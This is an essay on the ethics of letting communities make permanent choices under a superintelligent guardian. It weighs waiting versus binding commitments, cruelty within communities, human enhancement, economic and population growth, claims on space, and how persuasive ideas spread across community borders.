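Suppose a permanent choice is worth 100 to a community if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the community chooses today, it has a 0.6 chance of being right, so the choice is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. If it waits, it learns enough to raise that chance to 0.9, but the delay reduces the value of a right choice to 90, so the choice is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average. Waiting would still be better if the delay reduced the value by anything less than a third, or if waiting raised the chance of being right to anything above 0.67. If a wrong choice did as much harm as a right one does good, the case for waiting would be stronger, because choosing today would be worth 20 and waiting about 70.

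But a founder who dies during the wait gets none of the 81, whereas she would have gotten 60 from choosing today. If more than about 26% of the founders (13,000 of the 50,000) would die before the choice is made, the founders as a group do better by choosing today. Their descendants may still do better if the founders wait.

The result also depends on how many communities choose. In a world of a hundred equal communities, the average falls from 81 to 60 if all of them choose today, but only to 80.79 if one chooses today and the rest wait. That one community still gives up 21 points, so waiting remains good advice for its members, but the rest of the world has much less reason to force them to wait. If all hundred made the same choice today, there would be a 40% chance of losing everything, whereas the world could lose at most 1% from one community's confined mistake.

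### Objections to waiting

A refusal is also permanent for someone who is dying. A founder of the merging community who has six months to live cannot benefit from permission granted in fifty years. The guardian could offer her better medicine, or store a scan of her brain in case merging is allowed later. The covenant founder is easier to help, because she can live and die under her law without a promise that it will last. The abstaining farmers would refuse the medicine, but they need permanence least, since they can renounce technology every day of their lives.

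The number of people who lose out this way depends on how long the wait is. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that the long reflection might last only weeks or months, because AI would do most of the thinking. He objects that this confuses learning, which is acquiring more accurate beliefs, with becoming, which is changing what you value. AI can greatly speed up learning, but he thinks becoming requires experience and practice that take about as long as a human life. If an AI simulated a founder reflecting for centuries and told her she would end up caring most about a particular crystalline structure, that would give her no reason to start caring about it now. Torges adds in the same Forethought essay that people could finish in months only by handing the future to later selves who might seem extremely alien to them.

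If Torges is right, most of the founders would die during a wait long enough to change their values. Few would die during a wait of a year or two, but it would mainly correct mistakes about facts. It could be long enough to find out whether the merging process damages memory. It would not tell anyone what it is like to be merged. Torges, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, would say that a person can learn this only by being transformed. The case for a short universal delay is therefore much stronger than the case for one lasting centuries, at least while people still die.

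Temporary bans also tend to last. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one, could also describe a guardian that keeps extending a ban. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he recommends using the same process for good ends. The leading AI country might pause development for a month, then extend the pause by another month, then by several more, with better AI advice each time. Or a world convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year before its members renegotiate it. This seems sensible, but the officials running a pause may come to like the power it gives them, and their reasons for extending it may sound much the same whether or not it is still useful.

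The guardian could reduce this danger by letting the ban expire unless people vote to renew it, and by stating in advance what evidence would end it. Supporters of a ban can also point out that the living can still choose the covenant after two hundred years of needless delay, but the islanders cannot undo a mistaken one. The reply is fair, but it does not help the people who died during the delay.

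A ban on irreversible choices everywhere may also be impossible to apply consistently. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks whether humanity can eliminate existential risks without first making momentous, irreversible decisions, such as colonising space. Creating a guardian that nobody can overpower would probably be another such decision. Supporters of waiting therefore have to allow irreversible steps that protect everyone's other options, and someone has to decide which steps those are.

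Finally, communities that choose early produce evidence for everyone else. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) discusses a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances. In the invented example, the world loses 0.21 points on average when one community chooses early. The other ninety-nine would make up that loss if the early community's experience made them a quarter of a percentage point more likely to choose correctly.

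This objection is stronger for merging than for the other two choices. If the island could amend its law but had not done so for fifty years, outsiders would learn almost as much about life under the covenant as they would if the law were permanent. Only the final stage of a merger has to be irreversible for anyone to learn from it. Even then, a few hundred volunteers might provide most of the evidence, and the other founders could wait for their reports.

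### Rules between permission and refusal

The most promising compromise for the covenant and abstaining communities is a renewable commitment. The guardian would enforce the law for, say, twenty-five years, after which everyone then of age would vote on another term. A community that people still wanted would lose very little. If each vote had a 95% chance of success, the covenant would last 500 years on average and have about a 13% chance of lasting a thousand.

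Some founders would object that a vow they must renew every twenty-five years is not a covenant. They could still vow to keep the law for life, but the guardian would not hold them to it if they changed their minds. A more practical problem is that the elders run the schools and could raise children who would never think of voting against renewal. A secret ballot, with the law lapsing unless most adults vote to keep it, would help against intimidation but not against the effects of this upbringing.

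Waiting periods suit the merging community better, since a merged mind cannot lapse after twenty-five years. Each founder might live with removable implants for five years and then confirm her decision in private. The US Medicaid programme applies a smaller version of this rule to sterilisation, generally requiring thirty days between consent and the operation, but only seventy-two hours in certain emergencies. A similar exception could let dying founders merge sooner, although it would also hurry the people who are most frightened. Waiting periods catch impulsive decisions and allow time for new facts, but they do little to prevent a mistake that the founders would still make after five years.

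The guardian could also limit how many people are bound at once, so that a large reserve population always stays free to change course. If it allowed 10% of eight billion people to bind themselves, there would be room for 16,000 communities of 50,000 founders. Founders might rush to commit before the quota ran out, but a yearly lottery would remove most of the advantage of being early. The reserve would need to be varied as well as large, because if every devout person joined a covenant, the people left to reflect on behalf of humanity would all be secular. If more people wanted to bind themselves than the quota allowed, the guardian would have to keep some of them free against their will.

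## The case that some choices belong to everyone

Someone who favours postponement might say yes to the covenant founders after enough reflection, and someone who insists on effective exit might say yes once every islander could leave. On a further view, certain choices are not a community's to make, however long its members reflect and however easily they can leave. Three arguments support this view. The first is about cruelty inside a community, the second is about changing the human species, and the third is about how much good a divided world would fail to achieve. They rule out different choices, and a person can accept any of them without the others.

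### Wrongs inside a community

Suppose the covenant law orders the court to cut off a thief's hand. The guardian foresees this and could prevent it without injuring anybody, but does nothing because the islanders' law is their own business. States that fail to stop cruelty abroad can often say that they did not know, or that intervening would have killed more people than it saved, but a superintelligent guardian could rarely give either excuse.

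The guardian is also more involved than a bystander. It protects communities from invasion, so if the thief's cousins sail over from another country to rescue him, it turns their ship back. A security guard who kept the neighbours out of a house while the owner beat his wife would share the blame for the beating, and the guardian seems to be in a similar position. Barry and Okin would both want the guardian to step in. Barry would argue that a group's culture doesn't exempt it from the laws that protect everyone else from violence, and Okin that the members a group treats worst usually had the least say in its rules.

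Kukathas openly accepts the opposite conclusion. In a 1997 essay on toleration, he allows that a fully tolerant society might contain communities that force people to marry, refuse ordinary medicine and inflict cruel punishments. He argues that an authority with the power to end cruelty must first decide what counts as cruel, and people disagree about whether circumcision, boxing and month-long fasts are cruel. Authorities that set out to rescue people from customs they considered backward have a bad record. Canada's residential schools took Indigenous children from their families to improve them, and thousands of the children died.

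The two sides agree about more cases than this suggests. If an islander asks the court to flog him as a penance, Kukathas would allow it, and Barry probably would too, since he lets adults submit to rules that no state could impose on them. They disagree more clearly about the thief who accepted the law at twenty and begs the court at thirty to spare his hand. Barry would not let the earlier acceptance authorise mutilation. Kukathas would point out that the thief stayed, but he also bases a community's authority on its members' continuing acquiescence, and the thief has plainly stopped acquiescing. A tolerant guardian could therefore let him choose between taking the punishment and leaving for good, as people can in Tegmark's sectors. The island could then keep its law without maiming anyone who preferred exile.

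That compromise requires a victim who can understand the offer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs that a computer system does to minds running inside it. He imagines an AI that studies human psychology by simulating perhaps trillions of people in enough detail to make them conscious, and deletes them when they are no longer useful. The merging community could do this in its valley, and people outside might not notice.

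A right to leave doesn't help a mind that its makers start in the morning and delete at night. The reasons for toleration don't apply either, because the simulated minds never joined the community, no shared conviction brought them together, and nobody needs their acquiescence. So someone who would leave the thief to the court could still want the guardian to stop the valley from creating minds that suffer.

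The guardian would have trouble knowing when to act, because there is no agreed test for whether a computation is conscious. If the valley runs a billion simulations and each has a 1% chance of suffering, the expected number of victims is ten million, which seems like ample reason for a ban, but the same arithmetic would let the guardian shut down almost any large computer on a slight suspicion. The guardian could also commit the crime it was meant to prevent, if it predicted the islanders' behaviour by simulating them too closely. Bostrom was worried mainly about what a superintelligence might do inside itself.

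Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest some less obvious wrongs. Digital minds might have pleasant lives that were still far worse than they could have been, switching them off might amount to killing them, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. They also warn that if digital minds had full voting rights, a fast-growing digital population would soon outvote everyone else. A guardian that enforced answers to all these questions would effectively be running the valley. It would be safer to forbid only a short list of acts, such as killing, maiming, torture and creating minds in severe pain. That would allow some real wrongs, which anyone who takes Kukathas's warning seriously has to accept.

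### A new kind of human

The species argument concerns people outside the community. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose genes had been deliberately altered in a way that descendants would inherit. No country could sign with reservations.

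Annas and colleagues make two separate arguments about experiments that would alter the human species. The first is that no scientist, company or nation has the right to redesign humans, because the change concerns everyone. Only a body representing the whole world may approve it, and they think the United Nations is the only existing candidate. The second is that these experiments are dangerous. Altered humans would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might kill them first out of fear. Annas and colleagues therefore call the experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They want a ban rather than regulation because a ban makes a technology's supporters prove that it is safe before anyone uses it. The ban has to be international because laboratories can move. They accept that cloning could be justified in an extraordinary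 case, such as a catastrophe that left everyone sterile.

Gregory Stock, a supporter of genetic enhancement whom Annas and colleagues cite, doubted that such a treaty could work, arguing that every country would have an economic incentive to break it and capture the market. The United Nations discussed a narrower French and German proposal to ban human cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 countries abstaining, to suspend the talks for two years. National law has gone further. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) reports that more than 50 countries prohibit heritable changes and that 29 of them have ratified a binding European convention.

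A guardian could enforce what the United Nations could not, but that would not settle who decides. If the decision belongs to everyone, a large enough majority could approve a change as well as forbid one, though people who invoke this principle usually assume the vote would go their way. The rest of humanity might vote to alter the species over the objections of the farmers on the plateau.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a human essence that everyone shares, which he called Factor X. He warned that if some people engineered it out of themselves, the rest would lose their basis for claiming equality with them.

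The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that equality has a different basis. In his view, someone has the rights of a person because she can reason about what to do and can hold herself and others accountable. This is a threshold, so people who do these things better don't have more rights. Enhanced people would therefore be the moral equals of everyone else, even if biologists classed them as a new species. If they enslaved their neighbours, they would be wronging equals, as human slave-owners did.

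In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) develops a version of the species argument that doesn't require anyone to behave badly. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right compared with others. A sheep has more than a rock, and a person more than a sheep. Agar thinks enhancement could produce "post-persons", who would have more than a person. He agrees with Buchanan that there is a threshold, but compares it to placement in language classes. Students in an intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Likewise, all existing people might belong to one class, and a sufficiently enhanced being could move up to a higher one.

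Persons already seem to have the strongest protection possible, so it is unclear what a post-person could gain. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who holds that nobody's protection is absolute. Even if it would be right to sacrifice one person to save 10,000 others, it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number. Buchanan replies that nobody has described what would qualify a being for this higher moral status, and that a person with greater powers of reasoning would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Agar expects no such description, because anyone who fully understood a higher form of moral reasoning would already be capable of it. He infers that the higher status probably exists, because there are already three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and the range of possible minds above ours is vast.

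If Agar is right, ordinary people have a lot to lose. People sacrifice animals for benefits as well as in emergencies. For instance, researchers infect monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and the monkeys have little claim on those treatments until all the human patients have received them. Agar fears that post-persons could justifiably treat us the same way. We could not complain about their decisions, which would be correct, but we could complain about whoever created them, since nobody was obliged to create them.

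I find the step from three levels to a fourth weak because persons drew up the list and put themselves at the top.

 

A deeper disagreement is about why experimenters may not use people as they use monkeys. One explanation is that people can reason, and another is that nobody ranks above them. Agar favours the second, so he thinks the arrival of post-persons would lower everyone else's status. But if wiser aliens landed tomorrow, most people would not think they had lost their right to refuse medical experiments. That supports the first explanation, under which creating post-persons takes nothing away from anyone.

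The valley's plans would not break the treaty as written, because implants and uploading involve no embryo or pregnancy. But the treaty's reasoning still applies, and Annas and colleagues would presumably want the merger stopped until the whole world had approved it. Buchanan would regard the merged mind as a person with the same rights as a farmer on the plateau, and would want the guardian to treat it like any other powerful neighbour. Their disagreement over danger depends largely on the guardian. If it reliably prevents both enslavement and pre-emptive attacks, most of the danger disappears, leaving competition between enhanced and unenhanced populations.

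The harm Agar worries about is harder to prevent, because a guardian instructed to do whatever is morally right might side with the post-persons. A simple rule that no community may harm outsiders, whatever their moral status, would be safer. His argument also counts against building the guardian, if a superintelligence can have moral status.

### How much value a divided world could lose

The last argument applies even if no one is harmed. A community could treat everyone well, leave its neighbours alone, and still use its share of the world far less well than it could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that few futures qualify unless people deliberately aim for the best.

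One reason is that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. If variety matters, a world of happy, free people who are all identical may fall far short. In one toy model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several independent factors, and its value is the product of those scores. With five factors, the average score is 0.5, but the average value is only ½⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. With ten factors, a future that scored 0.9 on every one would be worth only about 0.35.

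*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which would be easy to produce. If anything, this omission makes the model too optimistic.

Another reason is scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies, and some uses of them would probably be far better than others. If twice the resources can do twice the good, what happens on Earth hardly matters compared with what happens elsewhere. A person can avoid this conclusion by holding that value has an upper limit, but she may face another problem. Suppose good and bad things each count towards their own limit, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit. If bad things count equally, one miserable solar system would get halfway to the lower limit and cancel half the value of an otherwise perfect universe.

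In the toy model, dividing the world into self-chosen communities removes the small chance of a mostly great future but does not lower the average outcome. If a thousand equal communities each draw a future at random and their values add up, the world will almost certainly end up with about 3% of the value of the best future. If the whole world draws a single future, it also gets about 3% on average, with a chance of roughly one in 1,300 of something mostly great. The argument against division therefore works only if a united humanity could choose better than at random, and better than communities could by copying one another's successes.

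Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people would unite on the right answer, even with superintelligent advice. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, because people want health and wealth for different purposes, and they will want different things once technology can serve each purpose precisely.

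The essay is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, for example, they can create beings who have both. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a numerical example in which deep ecologists want to leave nature alone and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side can expect 50 units of value if they fight for control with even odds, but gets 60 for certain if they agree on the ways of reducing suffering that disturb nature least.

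The covenant founders would be good trading partners because they want so little. If everyone alive received an equal share of the reachable galaxies, the 50,000 founders would own about 125,000 galaxies and have no use for any of them. They could exchange them for a guarantee of their island, but they would need to do so before fixing their law, while they could still accept new terms. The abstaining farmers could make a similar bargain. The merging community might be less willing, because a mind that can always use more computers may want every galaxy it can get.

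Trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of something different. In Forethought's example, two people who care most about worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a worse problem. If the islanders cared about digital minds, the valley could threaten to create a billion suffering ones unless the islanders paid it. Even paying the valley to treat its existing minds better might encourage it to make more. A guardian would have to forbid such cruelty before trading began, and Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably did this.

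Forethought also warns that majority rule could destroy value, because a majority may ban things that a minority prizes, even if the majority cares little about them. This counts against the species argument, which recommends giving every important choice to humanity as a whole. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in his earlier book. A low percentage need not mean a bleak world. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

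### If confinement works perfectly

If the guardian could confine every community's choice completely, so that nothing the merged minds did ever affected the next valley, the danger in the species argument would disappear. So would the sacrifices that Agar fears, because people outside would keep every protection they had. People could still argue that humanity as a whole should decide what humans become, but they would have to explain what an outsider loses when strangers in a sealed valley turn into something else.

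The argument from lost value still has some force because a sealed community can waste what it owns. But the founders of one community would hold only 1/160,000 of the galaxies, and they could trade most of that away before committing themselves. The loss becomes serious only if a large part of humanity seals itself off without trading.

If confinement is perfect, only the argument about wrongs inside a community keeps its full force. Confinement does not help the thief or the minds in the valley's computers, and it stops outsiders from rescuing them.

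## Whether one community's choice can be kept from closing options for others

Every argument for letting a community bind itself assumes that people outside keep the options they had. A community can take away some of those options without meaning any harm. The merging valley might let a virus escape, outbid its neighbours for land, or spread an idea that they find irresistible. A guardian could intervene in each case, but every remedy takes some freedom from somebody.

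### Physical danger and military power

Few people think a community should be allowed to poison its neighbours' water, so physical danger is the easiest spillover to justify stopping, but it is hard to detect in time. Readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman's proposal for a peacekeeping guardian, discussed biological laboratories that agree to inspect one another to show they are doing nothing sinister. One reader objected that voluntary inspections do little good if the weapon is cheap and easy to make.

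The guardian therefore has to take away more liberty when weapons are cheaper to make. If making a deadly virus requires fifty million dollars' worth of equipment, inspectors only need to visit a few thousand buildings. If someone can make one in a kitchen, the guardian has to watch kitchens, including those of the people on the plateau, who renounced AI.

Armies are easier to see, but the guardian has to stay stronger than all of them. Suppose it starts 1,000 times as capable as the merged minds and improves by 20% a year while they improve by 30%. They would catch up in 86 years. To prevent this, the guardian must either improve as fast as they do or hold them back, and holding them back takes away much of what the founders hoped to gain by merging. Another commenter on Neyman's essay listed what such a guardian would need, including control over access to space, monitoring of AI training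 and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks. He thought this came alarmingly close to authoritarian rule of the world, and preferred to rely on better defensive technology.

A community's AI might also find ways to hurt outsiders that the rules don't cover. A critic of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a plan for separate AI-built utopias, imagines a man called Bob who wishes nobody harm but insists that an ethical AI build his utopia. By his standards, an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob's AI therefore has a reason to reach Steve, a heretic who lives elsewhere, and it is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules protecting him. A guardian might notice the plan if it is cleverer than Bob's AI, which gives the guardian another reason to limit how capable any community's AI becomes.

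### Growth and reserved shares

A community can also crowd out its neighbours peacefully, by growing faster. Suppose two communities start with equal incomes, and one's income grows by 3% a year and the other's by 30%. Both rent land from a common stock of a million hectares, spend the same fraction of their income on rent, and get land in proportion to what they spend. The last column shows what happens if the guardian guarantees the slower-growing community at least a fifth of the land.

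| Year | Income of the slower community | Income of the faster community | Slower community's land under open competition | Slower community's land with a fifth reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 500,000 hectares | 500,000 hectares |
| 10 | 134 | 1,379 | 89,000 hectares | 200,000 hectares |
| 20 | 181 | 19,000 | 9,400 hectares | 200,000 hectares |
| 50 | 438 | 49.8 million | 9 hectares | 200,000 hectares |

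After 50 years the faster community is about 114,000 times the size of the slower one. Nobody has attacked or cheated anyone, and the slower community has more than quadrupled its income. But the rent on a hectare has risen about 249,000-fold, so the slower community's members can no longer afford to farm. They can still buy whatever the faster community makes cheaply, but that helps little if their way of life depends on land.

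The reserve starts to matter after about six years. While growth continues, it sets the faster community back very little, because a community growing at 30% a year makes up the loss of a fifth of its size in ten months. Once there is no new land or energy to find, the faster community can no longer make up the loss, and it has a fifth less than it could have had, for as long as the rule lasts.

The rule also restricts the people it protects. If the slower community can sell its share, it may do so one field at a time, like the farmer in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* who sells land to save a sick child. A ban on sales would prevent this but take away one of that farmer's ways to pay for treatment. Short leases would be a reasonable compromise, since farmers could rent out fields for ten years and the land would then return to them or their children.

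What the guardian reserves also matters. If it guaranteed the slower community a fifth of all income instead of a fifth of the land, the community would receive nearly ten million units in year 50, when its members earn 438. People who wanted to live from their own work would find it hard to keep doing so.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson suggests that growth may speed up after AGI, because countries could turn output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has output *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. Its growth rate is *k* times its current output, so the country with the larger output always grows faster.

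Suppose *k* = 0.001 and two countries have outputs of 60 and 40, so they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger country has 69% of their combined output after ten years, 86% after fifteen, and 98% after sixteen and a half. The formula gives it infinite output two months later, so its growth must slow before then. But a large gap has already opened, even though both countries followed the same rule and differed only in their starting output.

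Davidson thinks trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. A country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output, or joined a bloc that did. The United States has about a quarter of world output. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

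Davidson finds a different objection more convincing, that countries that are behind can copy technologies the leader had to discover. To outgrow everyone, the leader would probably need a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Davidson is tentative about these conclusions, and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying will become much harder once AIs do the research, since human spies can't infiltrate a company with no human staff. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

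A community the size of the merging valley would have to grow even faster. Davidson considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings. If these could double every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He thinks doubling that fast is unlikely just after AGI, and estimates about a year per doubling. At that rate the company would need nine years, assuming everyone else's wealth didn't grow.

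A guardian could slow such a community with an embargo, but that would also stop outsiders from buying things they want, perhaps including medicines. It could instead make the leading community share its technology. This would help neighbours who wanted to catch up but not the abstaining farmers, who don't want the technology on any terms and whom only a reserved share would help.

### Population and land

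The abstaining community could itself crowd out others by having many children. If its founding population of 50,000 doubled every twenty years, the plateau would have 1.6 million people after a century. If its territory stayed fixed, each person would have 1/32 as much land as each founder had.

The Amish, who farm with horses and limit their use of modern technology, are the nearest real example. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Almost all the growth comes from large families whose children mostly stay. The college says the population doubles about every twenty years, but by its own figures doubling would take about 22 years at the average growth rate since 2017, and 28 at the latest year's rate, when the population grew by 10,245. Even at the slowest of these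 rates, there would be eight billion Amish in about 400 years. Nobody expects this, but a guardian making permanent promises would have to think that far ahead.

So far, growing Amish communities have mostly moved to cheaper land. They founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and no settlement closed. According to Amish America's *Missouri Has Gained 21 New Amish Settlements Since 2015*, Amish settlers like Missouri partly because rural land there is affordable and free of zoning rules. Some also move to leave church districts whose practices they no longer agree with, so open land helps them leave as well as expand.

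Evidence is mixed on whether Amish settlement drives up land prices. Ifft and Gao (2019), in *Old Order Amish Settlements and New York Farmland Markets*, matched the locations of Amish church districts with farmland sales in New York between 1999 and 2015. The average parcel sold in 1999 had 0.3 districts within ten miles, compared with 1.2 in 2015. Land near the Amish was cheaper, which suggests that they look for cheap land, and its price rose about as fast as elsewhere or slightly slower. In the St. Lawrence region, however, where land has few uses other than farming, the Amish may have pushed up prices in the areas where they were most concentrated.

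But in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, one of the oldest Amish settlements, a banker told the public radio station CAI that farmland had risen from about $8,000 to $20,000 an acre over his career of more than thirty years. He attributed the increase to demand from Amish and Mennonite buyers, and said an acre now cost far more than farming it could justify. Some Amish families have left as a result. The increase works out at about 3% a year, though, and general inflation could account for much of it.

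A guardian could limit births, but few government policies have been more intrusive. Fixing each community's territory would be gentler, though children would live with the consequences of their parents' decision. Reserving all land for existing communities would protect slow-growing ones from being priced out, but it would leave fast-growing communities, and dissenters who wanted to found their own, with no new land to settle.

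### Claims on space

Space has far more room, so the guardian could offer growing communities land there. But whoever arrives first could take nearly all of it. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, as Davidson points out, so a country that controlled the rest would have a far larger economy than any other. Even if countries claimed space only in proportion to their wealth, a country that was far ahead at the time could make a temporary lead permanent.

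This may become a practical issue before anyone builds a guardian. In a podcast episode listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out, and how rivals might respond, for instance with jamming or attacks on launch sites.

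Neyman wants his guardian to prevent early claims to space. He imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other major powers all parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. We would not honour it today, because the powers of 1700 had no authority to speak for later generations and no idea how much they were giving away. Neyman thinks the same would be true if Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe with money or natural resources, and he would have the guardian stop Singapore's probes from leaving to settle it. He thinks parts of space should open to claims over time, but has not worked out how.

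One commenter thought the rule was unnecessary because the world would simply ignore an English claim to the galaxy. Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between them in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas and renegotiated it repeatedly, while other countries took almost no notice. The objection therefore works against claims on paper. But other countries could ignore the treaty because they had their own ships, and Portugal's claim lasted where it actually settled, as in Brazil, where most people still speak Portuguese. The objection is weaker against a probe that builds a factory on an asteroid, which is much more like a settlement than a treaty.

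Another commenter raised the harder problem of what happens if people never agree on how to divide space. Countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If the guardian bans war, something else must happen when talks fail, and what that is affects what each side can demand. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps the property they have now. Space has no similar default because nobody owns it.

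Suppose the merging valley wants most of the nearby asteroids and the plateau farmers want none. If space stays closed until everyone agrees, the farmers lose nothing by refusing, and the valley has to pay whatever they ask. If space goes to whoever gets there first, the valley has no reason to negotiate. If everyone alive gets an equal claim, the farmers can sell theirs at a price both sides accept. Equal claims seem fairest, but choosing them settles much of what the guardian was supposed to postpone. As the commenter noted, a major power that expected to do better without the guardian might refuse to let anyone build it.

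The guardian could reduce the stakes by opening space slowly. If it released 1% every decade in equal shares, 90% would remain unclaimed after a century. People who wanted to settle the rest would have to wait, which would be hardest on the merging community because it has the most use for the space.

### The spread of ideas

Reserved land does not help a community whose members come to want something else. Alexander's UniGov would let communities shut out unwanted media, but a community that shuts out everything may also keep its members from leaving.

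In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), Robin Hanson compares a utopia to a small human quarter in a city full of aliens. The "garden" is the life residents share with one another, which outsiders may not understand. The "world" is the whole city, whose inhabitants try to coordinate and often fail. The "wall" governs dealings between the two. The quarter is too small to supply all its needs, so residents have to trade through the wall with aliens they can't fully trust. Hanson thinks people in very different utopias may want similar walls, because a few general rules are easier to manage than a separate set for every kind of outsider.

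One rule he recommends is to pay for results. The covenant islanders could hire mainland engineers to keep their harbour deep and pay them by the metre, with no need to judge the engineers' methods or share their beliefs. This limits contact, but the islanders would still see the engineers' phones, and the islanders' children might ask for one.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) combines Hanson's picture with Nozick's framework. He asks how well communities pass on their way of life (cultural integrity) and how easily people and ideas cross their borders (permeability). Taking each as high or low gives four outcomes.

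| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities keep their character** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: each community is sealed, and nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: people move and learn from one another, and communities stay distinct |
| **Communities lose their character** | Cultural collapse: communities forget what they valued and cannot learn it again from others | Monocultural takeover: one way of life replaces all the others |

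Ramsahoye wants the top right outcome and regards the other three as threats to civilisation. An idea could take over without force, by spreading better than its rivals. He also thinks sealed borders would be a loss even in the unlikely event that every community was good and everyone lived in the one they preferred, because nobody could move later and the communities could not learn from one another.

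In a section of the article called "The Symmetry Problem", Aaron Aggarwal explains why the desirable outcome is hard to reach. Communities protect themselves from takeover by closing borders and filtering information, but these measures also trap members and silence dissent. Reopening the borders exposes them to takeover again. Communities can be forced to close even without a central authority, because if some send out very persuasive ideas, the others may all have to shut their borders to survive.

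A simple model from epidemiology shows how the trade-off gets worse as ideas become more persuasive. Suppose each community that adopts a new way of life would pass it on to *R* others on average if nothing blocked it. The idea dies out if borders block more than 1 − 1/*R* of these transmissions. If *R* is 1.5, that means blocking more than a third. If AI made the idea so persuasive that *R* was 20, it would mean blocking more than 95%. A border that strict would probably also block most of the letters, broadcasts and conversations from which an islander could learn that she was able to leave.

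Suppose a woman who has left the island writes to her sister there that divorce is easy on the mainland. The elders see an attack on the marriage law, while the sister may see the first useful information she has had in years. Because the letter is true, a guardian can't settle the disagreement by sorting facts from falsehoods.

The guardian might do better to regulate how people persuade. It could deliver the sister's letter but block ten thousand letters that an AI had written in her style, each designed to exploit one reader's fears. It could also let islanders request information without letting outsiders push it on them. These rules would restrict outsiders' speech somewhat and make the guardian the judge of what counts as manipulation. A commenter on Neyman's essay worried about a similar duty, because legitimate and illegitimate influence are hard to tell apart and a slightly wrong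 definition might make some outcome permanent.

Ramsahoye would go further and contain cultures that try to convert everyone. If defences against persuasion proved too weak to contain them, he would exclude them from the common system, or even eliminate them. This is hard to reconcile with the freedom the system is meant to protect. Nozick welcomed missionaries as long as they used persuasion, and a believer whose religion requires her to preach loses part of it if she may preach only at home.

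### Borders that open from one side

Some governments try to protect a community from outsiders without confining it. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, describes groups that know about the outside world and refuse contact in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), and counts at least 196 of them in ten countries. A Reuters report, *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), puts 124 of these in Brazil.

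Past contact with outsiders has been catastrophic for isolated peoples. In the 1970s, influenza brought by loggers and miners nearly wiped out the Matis of Brazil. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) quotes a survivor who lost everyone except two baby brothers and says her people got only a few machetes in return.

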